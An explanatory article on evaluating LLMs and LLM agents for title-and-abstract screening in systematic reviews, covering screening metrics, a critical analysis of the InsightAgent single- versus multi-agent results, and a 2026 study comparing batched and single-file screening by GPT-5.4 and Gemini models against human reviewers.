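# Screening citations for systematic reviews with LLM agents: how the results compare with human-built reviews

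## How citations are screened and how a screener is scored

A systematic review collects every existing study that meets criteria set in advance, assesses the quality of each one and combines the results. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) gives the examples of passive smoking and trans fats, where pooled studies shaped health guidance for millions of people. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of the average time a review takes, 61 and 67 weeks. Much of that time goes into screening, which means reading hundreds or thousands of search results to find the few studies that belong in the review.

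Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, now do this reading too. Researchers usually test a model on a finished human review by giving it the records that the reviewers screened and counting how many of the included studies it keeps. The resulting percentages depend on how the review was produced, what the model had to do, and which of several scores the researchers report.

### From question to synthesis

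Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health care and sets standards for them, divides a review into ten steps in its training slides *Searching for studies* (2022), from defining the question to updating the finished text. Fewer steps are enough to explain screening. Reviewers first state a question, for instance whether vitamin supplements help against COVID-19, and write down which populations, treatments and kinds of study are eligible. They then search databases such as PubMed. Each record the search returns is one citation, usually a title and an abstract, and the records together form the corpus. In title-and-abstract screening, the reviewers discard the records that plainly do not fit. They then obtain the full text of the rest and decide which studies to include. In the last step, synthesis, they extract the results of the included studies and combine them,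 often by the statistical pooling known as meta-analysis.

Screening removes most of the records a search finds. In one extreme case, a review of antibiotics and a resistant hospital bacterium, the search found 21,116 records, of which 322 passed the first screening and 25 were included in the review. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) used this review as test material. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites field data with a median of 2,928 records per review, of which about 8% go on to full-text reading and 1% into the synthesis. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of roughly two records a minute for an experienced person, so screening 10,000 records takes about 83 hours. It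 estimates that the same job takes the model GPT-5.6 Sol three and a half minutes and costs 41 dollars.

People usually screen citations in pairs. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* requires at least two people, working independently, to make the final decision on whether each study is eligible. For the first pass through titles and abstracts, Cochrane considers a second reader desirable but not mandatory. Using two readers reduces mistakes and the influence of one person's biases. Single reviewers can miss up to 13% of the relevant articles, according to studies that Aigner and colleagues cite. The two work independently because a second reader who already knows the first verdict is a weaker check on it. Under a library guide from Imperial College London, each reader answers yes, no or maybe, and a third person is brought in if the two cannot settle a disagreement.

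A study can also have more than one record. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that one clinical trial may appear in a main article, a registry entry and several later publications. Cochrane wants the final lists to count studies. A screener that keeps the main article and drops two secondary ones has found the study, but a count of records would show two misses. The same decisions can therefore get different scores depending on whether an evaluation counts records or studies.

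### What the model receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement, the model gets one prompt per record. Sciurti and colleagues' prompt contained a description of the review's topic, instructions with the inclusion criteria, and the record's title and abstract. The model had to answer with a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the record belonged in the review. The researchers then applied a cut-off, for example 50, and counted every record at or above it as included. In their three reviews, between 7% and 14% of records had no abstract, and the model scored these from the title alone.

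The browser extension that Kataoka and colleagues built has the model return a probability of inclusion, a list of reasons and the passages of the abstract that support them. Its prompt tells the model to include a record when in doubt. The user then sets the cut-off with a slider and sees how many records each setting would keep. The same model can therefore screen cautiously or strictly, so a score applies to the combination of model, prompt and cut-off.

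The screening setup also includes a rule for unusable answers. Sciurti and colleagues set these to 0, which excludes the record. This hardly mattered in their data, because at most 0.3% of answers were unusable. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, a set of recommendations for evaluating LLM screening, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) argue that a record the model cannot classify should go to a person instead. That is the safer default, because a technical fault then leads to a little extra reading rather than a possible lost study.

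An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps instead of answering a single prompt. It chooses what to read next and keeps notes on what it has found. *Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces InsightAgent, which first arranges the records on a map, with those closest to the research question near the centre. An agent starts there and picks each next record from the eight nearest neighbours of the one it has just read. After each record it can adjust its reading strategy, and it merges its summaries of relevant studies into a running memory.

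When each record is screened with a separate prompt, every record gets a verdict and the reading order doesn't affect the results. The results do depend on the order when an agent chooses which records to open. The agent can miss a relevant study by never opening its record or by reading the abstract and rejecting it, and recall doesn't distinguish between these errors. Memory can help the agent apply the criteria consistently, but it can also carry an early misreading into later decisions.

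A system described as "multi-agent" may still do the simple kind of screening. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a lead agent that directs four specialised ones. One of these writes screening guidance for the prompt, based on the criteria and up to 200 sample records. The model then screens each record in a single call, returning a one-sentence reason and one of five labels from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". The system drops only records with one of the two "exclude" labels.

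Earlier screening tools such as Abstrackr and ASReview learn from a person's decisions on the first few records, rank the remaining records by likely relevance, and update the ranking as the person continues. They need human labels to start, whereas a language model can start from the written criteria.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Researchers score a screener against a reference standard, which is a set of human decisions that they treat as correct. Each record then falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a relevant record that the screener keeps, and a false positive (FP) is an irrelevant record that it keeps. A true negative (TN) is an irrelevant record that it excludes, and a false negative (FN), or miss, is a relevant record that it excludes. The usual scores are ratios of the number of records in these groups.

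- Recall, or sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of relevant records that the screener keeps.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of kept records that are relevant.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of irrelevant records that the screener excludes.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all records, the share of decisions that are correct.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

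F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, lies closer to the smaller of the two, so a screener needs both high recall and high precision to get a high F1.

Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, of which 20 are relevant. A screener keeps 60, and 18 of those are relevant. It has missed 2 relevant records, kept 42 irrelevant ones, and correctly excluded the other 938. Recall is 18/20, or 90%. Precision is 18/60, or 30%, so people will read a little over three full texts for every relevant one. F1 is 0.45. Accuracy is (18 + 938)/1,000, or 95.6%.

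Accuracy can be high even when a screener finds no relevant records. A program that excluded every record without reading any would be right about all 980 irrelevant records and score 98%. Madeyski and colleagues found a real case when they reanalysed a benchmark of 18 language models that Delgado-Chaves and colleagues had published in 2025. On one review with 4,496 records, the model Gemma 7B had an accuracy of 96.2% and a specificity of 100%, but found none of the 172 relevant records. Even so, 17 of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined reported accuracy.

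### Why a higher F1 can mean a worse screener

Now take a second screener on the same 1,000 records. It keeps only 20, and 12 of them are relevant.

| | First screener | Second screener | Excluding everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Relevant records found (TP) | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Relevant records missed (FN) | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Irrelevant records kept (FP) | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 0% |
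| Precision | 30% | 60% | undefined |
| Specificity | 95.7% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 |
| F2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0 |

The second screener scores better on accuracy, precision, specificity and F1, but it misses eight studies and the first misses only two. Most review authors would prefer the first, because correcting a false positive only takes the time to open a paper and reject it. Nobody reads the full text of a record rejected in the first pass, so a false negative is "typically unrecoverable in later screening stages", according to *CARF* (2026), a paper on training models to screen.

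F1 does not account for this. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so a missed study (FN) and an unnecessary paper (FP) lower the score by the same amount. In the example, the first screener finds six more studies than the second but leaves 34 more unnecessary papers to read. It is the better choice if one missed study is worse than about 5.7 wasted readings. Madeyski and colleagues suggest a default ratio of ten to one. With that weighting, the first screener's errors add up to 42 + 20 = 62 and the second's to 8 + 80 = 88. They concede that they have no independent justification for ten, and advise review teams to ask the people who will use the review what ratio is appropriate. More misses are acceptable in a quick overview of a field than in the evidence behind a drug recommendation.

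The benchmark they reanalysed contains a real pair like this. On the review with 172 relevant records, two Llama models had the same F1 of 0.31, but one missed 125 relevant records and kept 82 irrelevant ones, while the other missed 90 and kept 281.

F-beta scores correct for this by giving recall more weight. Aigner and colleagues write the general formula in counts:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × TP / [(1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP]

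With β = 1 this is F1. With β = 2 a miss weighs four times as much as a false positive, and the first screener overtakes the second, 0.64 to 0.60. Kataoka and colleagues tuned their screener with β = 7, which weights a miss 49 times as heavily. With that weighting, the first screener in the example would score 0.87. The second scores 0.60 at every β because its precision and recall are equal. The ranking changes at β = √3, about 1.7. The data don't determine the right β, so a team that chooses it after seeing the results can also choose which screener ranks first. Zabaleta and Lin use F2 as their main score for choosing between models because they consider missed studies the more serious error. Li and colleagues also consider F2 more suitable for screening than F1, but they rank their models by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, because F1 and F2 don't count the irrelevant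 records that a screener correctly excludes.

*Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) cites a comparison of 14 abbreviated search methods on 60 Cochrane reviews and concludes that a review can reach the same result without every relevant study. It proposes scoring screeners by how much their omissions would change the review's findings. The idea is sound, but it requires the results of the missed studies. A team relying on the screener in a new review does not have those results, so recall remains the more practical measure.

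Some published recall figures also reflect how many irrelevant records were correctly excluded. Xue and colleagues report "macro" recall, also known as balanced accuracy, which averages recall for the relevant records and recall for the irrelevant ones. They warn that it does not isolate recall for the relevant records. A program that excludes everything would score 50%. ReviewPilot reached a macro recall of 0.861 with one model on 5,614 records, 854 of them relevant, and kept 27.4% of the corpus. Together, those numbers imply a respectable recall of about 89% for the relevant records, but also nearly a hundred misses that the macro figure does not show.

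A recall figure can also rest on very few studies. Zabaleta and Lin combined the votes of several models and found a setting with perfect recall and a precision of 27.5%. Accepting a recall of 98% raised precision to 41%, so catching the last few studies added a lot of reading. Their test set came from a sample of 2,000 records with only 52 relevant ones, so a handful of hard cases could have changed these figures. They then applied the perfect-recall setting to 40,981 new records. It excluded 36,816, and people confirmed 1,767 of the rest as relevant. In a random check of 500 exclusions, the researchers found two errors, a rate of 0.4%. Because so many records were excluded, even that low rate would mean about 150 missed records and a recall nearer 92% than 100%. Two errors are too few for a firm estimate, though, and the true number of missed records could be much lower or several times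 higher.

### Studies that the search never found

All these scores measure performance only on the records that the search retrieved. Suppose that 25 relevant studies exist and the search in the example retrieved 20 of them. The first screener kept 18, so its recall is 90% within the corpus but 72% across all relevant studies. No screener could have exceeded 80% on the second measure, because the search missed the other five studies. In a real review nobody knows how many relevant studies exist, so researchers can only calculate recall within the corpus.

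Review authors write broad queries so that their searches miss fewer relevant studies, and they accept many irrelevant records in return. Li and colleagues list the usual supplements: checking the references of key papers and the later papers that cite them, going through selected journals and conference proceedings, and asking experts. When researchers test a screener on a finished review, they normally inherit that review's search, including its omissions. Qiu and colleagues, for example, rebuilt their test corpora from the search strategies that the original authors had published. A perfect score in such a test means that the screener found the studies that the human authors found, but the test cannot detect a study that both the search and the authors overlooked.

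The distinction matters more when a system also runs the search. ReviewPilot can query PubMed, arXiv and the open index OpenAlex, and in two demonstration projects Xue and colleagues took at most 1,000 results from each. Such a limit can make a review miss more studies than a weak screener would, without changing the screening score. Studies can also be lost after the first pass. In the biomedical project, the system kept 1,705 records but could not obtain the full text of 336 of them. Unless someone finds those papers by hand, the review will miss any relevant ones among them, even though the screener correctly kept them.

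## InsightAgent: fifteen published reviews, one agent against about nine

InsightAgent, whose agents choose their own route through a map of the records, was tested with one agent working through a whole corpus and with several agents that each took a part of it. Qiu and colleagues released the study in April 2025 and presented it that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They ran the agents on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Both models date from 2024, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current models, and the comparison between one agent and several is of more lasting interest. With both models, splitting the corpus raised recall by about ten percentage points and precision by seven to ten. The cause is less clear, because splitting also changed how much each agent had to read, where it started and what it remembered.

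### Fifteen corpora of very different sizes

Qiu and colleagues reran the PubMed searches for fifteen published biomedical reviews, which returned between 72 and 7,356 records per review. The agents read only titles and abstracts, but the reference standard was the list of studies that the human authors had included after a second pass, in which they read the full texts.

That makes high precision hard to reach, because abstracts often omit the detail that later leads a reviewer to reject a paper. Kataoka and colleagues cite field data in which only about one in eight records that pass a human first screening ends up in the synthesis. InsightAgent's precision without human help was between 52% and 62%, so it screened much more strictly than people usually do at this stage. A strict first pass risks losing more studies.

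Qiu and colleagues report a mean inclusion rate of 5.7%, but their appendix table lists about 345 included studies among 25,398 records, a pooled rate of 1.4%. Both figures can be right because the mean gives every review the same weight, regardless of size. For example, suppose one hypothetical review includes 18 of 72 records (25%) and another includes 37 of 7,356 (0.5%). Their mean rate is nearly 13%, but their pooled rate is only 0.7%.

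The pooled rate gives a better idea of how rare the relevant records were. A screener that picked records at random would have a precision equal to the prevalence, so GPT-4o's 51.9% is about nine times what chance would give if the prevalence is 5.7%, and about 38 times if it is 1.4%. By the pooled figures, the average task had about 1,700 records, of which 23 belonged in the review.

### From a map to separate readers

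InsightAgent first lays the records out on a circular map. Qiu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *VADIS*, described a map of this kind, which they had designed to help clinicians explore medical literature. Their system represents each word or word fragment as a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, that captures its meaning in context. It then compares every fragment with the user's query and computes an attention score, which is higher the more closely the fragment relates to the query. The relevance of a record is the sum of these scores:

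relevance of record d to query p = Σ attention(p, t), over all fragments t in d

The system uses the same scores as weights when it combines the fragments into one embedding for the whole record. A record's position therefore depends on the query. For example, two trials that tested different drugs in children with ADHD lie close together if the query is about study populations, and further apart if it is about treatments.

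An algorithm then gives each record its own cell on the circular grid. For each record it looks for the free cell that minimises

w_s × (distance between the embeddings of record and cell) + w_r × (difference between their relevance scores)

where w_s and w_r set how much similarity and relevance count. After placing a record, the algorithm makes the surrounding cells a little more like it. Over many rounds, similar records gather in the same area and the most relevant ones move towards the middle.

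This way of scoring puts records without an abstract at a disadvantage in screening. Attention scores are never negative, so a record with only a title has less text to add up and will tend to score lower. Such records are common, as the corpora of Sciurti and colleagues showed. If InsightAgent computes relevance in the same way, they end up near the edge of the map, and an agent that starts in the middle reaches them late or never.

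The next step divides the map by topic with K-means, a standard clustering method. It starts from k provisional centres, assigns every record to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its records, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. InsightAgent chooses k with the elbow method, which runs K-means with different values of k and measures how far the records lie from their cluster centres. More clusters always shorten these distances, so the method picks the k after which the improvement becomes small. In the fifteen reviews this gave about nine clusters, so an average cluster held a little under 200 records.

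Each cluster gets its own agent, which works outwards from the centre of the map, from neighbour to neighbour. It keeps its own memory and has no record of what the other agents have read. At the end, the system merges the agents' findings into one synthesis. It only has to join the lists of selected studies, but for the written review it must also reconcile the agents' summaries, which can introduce errors even if every agent screened its own records well.

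In the comparison condition, one agent covers the whole map with a single memory.

### Better choices from a similar number of records

| Model | Arrangement | Recall | Precision | F1 | Records kept per relevant study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One agent | 60.9% | 44.7% | 51.6 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | Split by topic | 71.1% | 51.9% | 60.0 | 1.37 |
| GPT-4o | Split, expert steering | 98.5% | 79.8% | 88.2 | 1.23 |
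| Llama 3.3 | One agent | 56.6% | 52.0% | 54.2 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.3 | Split by topic | 66.4% | 62.4% | 64.3 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.3 | Split, expert steering | 87.9% | 80.1% | 83.8 | 1.10 |

The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of records kept for each relevant study in the corpus. Without an expert, this ratio hardly differs between one agent and several. Applying GPT-4o's scores to all 345 included studies gives about 470 records kept and 210 studies found for the single agent, and about 473 kept and 245 found for the agents on the split corpus. These counts are approximate, because the published scores may be averages over reviews. Still, on these counts, the split agents found more studies because they chose records better, not because they kept many more.

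They also missed about 100 of the 345 studies. With GPT-4o, the better of the two models, the miss rate was 29%, more than twice the highest rate that Aigner and colleagues cite for single human reviewers. Neither arrangement could have replaced the first screening of a real review.

Qiu and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how much of the ten-point gain would recur in a second run. Treating the 345 studies as a random sample gives a margin of about seven points either way. That margin leaves out the variation between runs of the same model and the tendency of studies from one review to be similarly easy or hard. The nearly identical gain with Llama 3.3 makes pure luck less likely, although both models worked on the same fifteen reviews. Xue and colleagues ask that evaluations of ReviewPilot report the uncertainty across repeated runs.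 Changing only how the screening is arranged can also bring up new candidates. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), a late run in batches of ten kept 13 records that four earlier workflows had all dropped.

The InsightAgent paper incorrectly gives GPT-4o's precision as 41.9% in the running text. The table has 51.9%, which fits the F1 of 60.0, while a precision of 41.9% would have given an F1 of 52.7.

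### One F1 for fifteen reviews

All six F1 scores equal the harmonic mean of the recall and precision next to them, to the first decimal. The mean of fifteen separate F1 scores would almost never match so closely, so Qiu and colleagues must have computed F1 from the overall recall and precision. If these are averages over the reviews, the resulting F1 overstates performance on the typical review.

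If a screener has 100% recall and 20% precision on one review, and the reverse on another, its F1 is 33% on both. But its average recall and average precision are both 60%, so an F1 calculated from those averages is 60%. The F1 of the averages is never lower than the average of the F1 scores, and the two are equal only if the ratio of recall to precision is the same in every review.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) shows how large the difference can be in real data. Its agents look for the files needed to answer a question, and the evaluation averages F1 separately from recall and precision. The best method had an average recall of 53.3% and an average precision of 69.9%. The harmonic mean of those two averages is 60.5, but the average F1 was 56.1. For another method, the figures were 55.2 and 51.3, respectively. InsightAgent's 60.0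 could be too high by a similar amount. The advantage of splitting would probably remain, because both sides of the comparison use the same calculation.

Averaging also hides how much results vary between reviews. An average recall of 71% could mean about 71% on every review, or complete recall on small corpora and less than half on large ones. In the second case, InsightAgent would fail where reviewers most want help with the reading. Scores for each review, listed with the size of its corpus, would show whether recall drops on large corpora.

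### Less text for each agent

Qiu and colleagues favour focus as the explanation, because each agent works on a smaller and more coherent set of papers. There is good evidence that language models become less reliable as their input grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 with short inputs to 69.7 with 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). At 350 to 400 tokens per title and abstract, 32,000 tokens is only 80 to 90 records.

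Anchan and Sen describe the choice between one agent and several as a trade-off. A single agent carries everything it has read, so its chance of error rises with each step. If fresh agents take over at intervals, each starts with a short context, but information may get lost when one agent hands over to the next. Splitting pays once the errors it avoids outweigh the errors from the handovers. Their example is an agent reconciling a ledger, with a task description of 1,000 tokens and 400 new tokens per step. They assume that the probability of failure ε depends on the number of tokens c in the context as follows:

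−log(1 − ε) = 0.002 + 0.000005 × c

They chose plausible values and did not measure them. Since 400 tokens is also about the length of a title and abstract, the formula can illustrate the effect on screening. One agent that judges 90 records and keeps them all in its context would get about eight wrong on average. Nine agents that judge ten records each, without passing notes to each other, would get 1.6 wrong in total. Ninety separate calls with one record each would get 0.8 wrong.

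In this example, splitting removes most of the errors even without clever clusters, and the best number of records per context is one. The effect in InsightAgent is probably smaller, because its agents carry condensed summaries and their context grows by less than a full abstract per record. Anchan and Sen also tested their model on a real ledger task. They measured how fast a single agent deteriorated and how much a handover hurt performance, and predicted that splitting would do better in chains of more than ten steps. It did at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the split system's success rates were within nine percentage points of the prediction. They tested only one language model on one task, and a ledger differs from a corpus because each entry can depend on earlier ones.

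In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) focus on how much the parts of a long input depend on each other. They split inputs among several workers and distinguish three sources of error: links between parts that no single worker sees, confusion that grows with the length of the input, and mistakes in merging the results. They cut inputs of 128,000 tokens into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Splitting helped with finding the kth largest number in a list, answering questions and summarising. It made little difference for looking up a single value. It failed when the model had to name a masked character in a long dialogue, because the clues were spread over the whole text.

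Screening has few links of this kind. Whether a record is eligible depends on the criteria and the record itself, and rarely on other records, except when several report the same trial. By Xu and colleagues' analysis, splitting a corpus should therefore do little harm and may help a good deal. Their results also cast doubt on how InsightAgent sets the number of agents. On one question-answering task, the best chunk size was 32,000 tokens for GPT-4o mini and 16,000 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The elbow method uses only how the records group by topic, so it would choose the same number of clusters however well the model handles long inputs.

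### More starting points, and permission to skip

A single agent follows one route through the map. If the relevant studies lie in several areas separated by irrelevant studies, the agent must cross the gaps one neighbour at a time, and what it has read so far gives it little reason to do so. Agents assigned to separate clusters start in several areas at once. Each also starts with the records that the map ranks highest in its cluster, so the team spends more of its reading near the centre, where relevant records are most common. This could raise both recall and precision even if the agents judged each abstract no better than a single agent would.

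Another possible reason is that the agents' prompt allows them to skip papers that repeat what they have already read. This makes sense for a readable summary of a field, but a systematic review needs those papers because confirming results are a reason to trust a finding. For example, if four trials of equal size find the same effect, pooling them halves the standard error compared with a single trial. An agent that follows the instruction will leave out eligible studies, which will count as misses in its recall score.

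The instruction affects the two arrangements differently. A single agent compares each new paper with everything it has read, so more and more papers look familiar. When several agents work separately, each starts with an empty memory and finds fewer repeats. Clustering by topic works against this, because it gives the most similar papers to the same agent. But the split agents kept about the same number of records as the single agent, and they should have kept clearly more if weaker skipping were the main cause of the gain. Skipping may well explain part of the low recall in both arrangements but little of the difference between them.

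### Comparisons that would separate the causes

The simplest control would divide the same records at random into the same number of groups and give each agent a map of its own group. If these agents did as well as the topical ones, the topical clusters would be unnecessary, and the gain from using several agents would probably come from each having less to read. If they did better, the reason might be that random groups contain fewer papers that look like repeats. Qiu and colleagues do not report this control.

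The nearest substitute is the work on finding data files, *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, which also groups documents with K-means and gives each group to one agent. It compares 2, 4, 8 and 16 clusters on collections of at least 100 files. More clusters generally gave better answers, but they also meant more agents and more text processed in total. Grouping files by content also worked better than grouping them by file name, so how documents are grouped can matter, at least when a central agent asks the others for help with a question. But both groupings were meaningful, so this comparison does not show how a random one would do either.

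The same problem affects InsightAgent. Qiu and colleagues do not report letting the single agent open as many records as the other agents could together. If each agent has the same step limit, nine agents can open nine times as many records as one, and the single agent may have missed studies because it stopped earlier.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a rule for such cases: a gain counts in favour of the multi-agent system only if the simpler system had at least as many resources. On 14 combinations of models and tests in that audit, five debating agents got 71.5% of answers right, compared with 67.0% for a single run. A majority vote over five answers, with no debate, got 74.7%. Across nine published studies, 53 of the 123 comparisons in which agents had beaten a single run became ties or losses once the simpler method could also use several samples. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent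 LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that, with equal budgets for intermediate reasoning, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts.

These results do not imply that splitting a corpus will fail. Agents in a debate usually all read the same prompt, so they cannot get new information by talking to each other. InsightAgent's agents read different records, so together they can cover more of the corpus. But until someone tests a single agent that does the same total amount of reading, the ten-point gain could come from the division of labour, the additional reading, or both.

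A second useful control keeps one agent but clears its memory after every 200 records or so and sends it to a new part of the map. A third removes the permission to skip records. For review teams, though, the most informative comparison is with a method that uses no agents and has the model judge each record in a separate call with the same prompt. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a large group of screening studies that work this way. The method needs no map and keeps the context as short as possible, but Qiu and colleagues did not compare InsightAgent with it. It has also become cheap. At the price that Li and colleagues estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a call for each of the 25,398 records in all fifteen reviews would cost a little over 100 dollars. An agent that chooses what to read saves money by leaving records unopened, but at such prices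 the saving hardly justifies the risk of missing a study.

Later agent systems use newer models. *AgentSLR* covers the whole process, from search to report, for nine World Health Organization priority pathogens. It compares five frontier models and cuts the time per review from about seven weeks to 20 hours.

### Baselines that had to return 100 records

Qiu and colleagues also compared InsightAgent with two methods that rank records. BM25 is a long-established search formula that scores a text by how often the query's words occur in it, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for length. AutoSurvey is a language-model system for writing survey articles. Both had to return 100 records for each review.

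The reviews include an average of 23 studies each, so this requirement severely limits precision. Even a perfect ranking would put 77 irrelevant records in the list of 100, for a precision of 23%. With perfect recall, that gives an F1 of about 37, so no method could reach InsightAgent's 60.0 under this requirement. The choice of 100 is also arbitrary, since the smallest corpus has only 72 records and a list of 100 would contain all of them.

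On a list of fixed length, precision also adds no information to recall, because both divide the same count by a fixed number. If a list of 100 contains 18 of 23 relevant studies, recall is 18/23 and precision is 18/100. Only recall can be compared meaningfully, and the baselines have an advantage on it because their lists are longer than InsightAgent's, which kept just over 30 records per review.

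A fairer test would cut each ranking at the number of records that InsightAgent kept. With 23 relevant studies and a list of about 32 records, a perfect ranking could reach a precision of about 72%. The test should also include the map itself as a baseline, by taking the 32 records closest to the centre. In the VADIS tests, Qiu and colleagues checked how often the passage with the right answer was among the first ten results. On questions about clinical notes, it was there in 70.1% of cases with their relevance score and 54.2% with BM25. A good part of InsightAgent's lead over BM25 could therefore come from the relevance score, which is calculated before any agent reads a record.

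### An expert who can move the agents

Scores were highest when an expert followed the agents on the map and corrected them. GPT-4o's recall rose from 71.1% to 98.5% and its precision from 51.9% to 79.8%. For the 345 studies, that would mean missing about 5 instead of 100, and including about 86 irrelevant records instead of 227. Llama 3.3 improved less, to a recall of 87.9% and a precision of 80.1%.

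One way to intervene was to drag an agent to an article it had missed. In an example from the paper's appendix, a review of the antiviral drug remdesivir, the expert did this 15 times. The final selection contained only 11 studies, so much of it was the expert's work. The published review had included 9 studies. If the 11 include all 9, recall is 100% and precision is 82%, close to the averages for the steered GPT-4o runs. That calculation counts the two additional studies as errors, but they might be eligible studies that the original reviewers overlooked or judged differently. Someone would have to check their full texts to find out.

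The steered scores are hard to interpret because Qiu and colleagues do not say whether the experts had seen the list of studies in the published review. An expert who had seen it could drag the agent from one listed study to the next, and the evaluation would then compare the published list with itself. Even without the list, an expert would know the major trials in the field. Using that knowledge is legitimate, because a team working on a new review would have it too, but the scores would then measure the expert as much as the system.

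Some evidence suggests that the experts did not simply copy the list of included studies. An expert trying to reproduce the list could have done so with Llama 3.3 as well, but recall with that model was only 87.9%. On the other hand, 98.5% is remarkably high. Qiu and colleagues say a clinician needs about an hour and a half for a review with InsightAgent. At two records a minute, a person can read 180 records in that time, roughly a tenth of an average corpus. To find almost every study that another team had included, the expert must either have known where to look or have been guided very well by the map.

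The paper's other main result is that, in a user study with nine medical professionals, the map and the opportunity to intervene improved the quality of the written reviews by 27.2%, to 79.7% of the quality of reviews written by people. A review can read well and still omit a third of the eligible studies, so this rating is not a substitute for measuring recall.

A convincing test of steering would use experts who have no access to the published review, and record for every included study whether an agent or the expert found it first. A second group of experts would get the same map and the same 90 minutes, but no agents. If they found nearly as many studies as the first group, the map and the experts' own knowledge would explain the results.

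## One file, batches of records, and the same run repeated

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, by Nikol Figalová, Lynn Huestegge and Anne Böckler-Raettig of the University of Würzburg, also reports higher recall with a divided corpus, although the records were not grouped by topic as they are in InsightAgent. In this 2026 psychology review, GPT-5.4 found 82.6% of the eligible records when it received the records in files of about 100, but only 66.8% when it received all 1,131 in one file. When the researchers repeated one of the runs, the second run found almost the same number of eligible records as the first, but not the same ones.

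### A subject without clear keywords

The review collected research on how people interpret each other's gaze, such as what eye contact or an averted look means to them. Screening for this is harder than for a typical drug review, where the abstract usually names the drug, the patients and the type of trial. Many studies track eye movements without examining what a gaze means socially, and some that do examine it don't use the expected terms. The criteria also included studies of how people read a robot's gaze but excluded studies that focused on a clinical group.

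Figalová and colleagues registered their main comparisons in February 2026, before any screening, which makes it harder to pick favourable comparisons afterwards. Their search had returned 5,291 unique records. The review lead discarded 4,160 from the titles alone, and the other 1,131 became the test set. Removing the obvious exclusions made the test harder than screening a whole corpus and left a set in which at least 28% of the records were eligible. In the field data that Kataoka and colleagues cite, only about 1% of records reach the synthesis.

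The review lead screened all 1,131 records. Four master's students in psychology also screened them, each reading a different part, which was a human version of corpus splitting. Seven model runs followed in March 2026, using the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. People and models used the same criteria and labels. Labelling a record "include" or "unclear" counted as keeping it.

To establish which records were eligible, the researchers looked for the full text of every record that at least one of four screeners had kept: the review lead, the student team, GPT-5.4 in batches and Gemini 3 in batches. They obtained 859 of the 922 texts, and the review lead judged 316 of them eligible. Recall in this study is the share of those 316 records that a screener kept.

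### Twelve files against one

| Screener | Records kept | Eligible records found | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 477 (42.2%) | 262 | 82.9% | 59.5% | 0.693 |
| Student team | 509 (45.0%) | 260 | 82.3% | 55.6% | 0.663 |
| GPT-5.4, batches of about 100 | 493 (43.6%) | 261 | 82.6% | 56.4% | 0.670 |
| GPT-5.4, same run repeated | 509 (45.0%) | 262 | 82.9% | 55.7% | 0.667 |
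| GPT-5.4, groups of ten | 503 (44.5%) | 252 | 79.7% | 55.3% | 0.653 |
| GPT-5.4, one file | 391 (34.6%) | 211 | 66.8% | 58.0% | 0.621 |
| Gemini 3, batches of about 100 | 714 (63.1%) | 244 | 77.2% | 36.4% | 0.494 |
| Gemini 3, one file | 667 (59.0%) | 209 | 66.1% | 38.4% | 0.486 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, batches of about 100 | 641 (56.7%) | 265 | 83.9% | 45.5% | 0.590 |

Precision and F1 cover only the records whose full text the review lead assessed.

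When GPT-5.4 screened the records in batches, it did about as well as the human reviewers, both at finding eligible records and at limiting how many were left to read. When it was given all the records in one file, it kept 102 fewer records and lost 50 eligible ones. Its precision hardly changed, so a team that checked only the records it kept would not have noticed the problem.

With one file, Gemini 3 had nearly the same recall as GPT-5.4 but left 276 more records to read in full. It kept 59.0% of all records and found 66.1% of the eligible ones, while a random selection of the same size would have found about 59%. In batches, it kept 63.1% of all records and found 77.2% of the eligible ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest recall, finding three more eligible records than the repeated GPT-5.4 run and keeping 132 more records in total.

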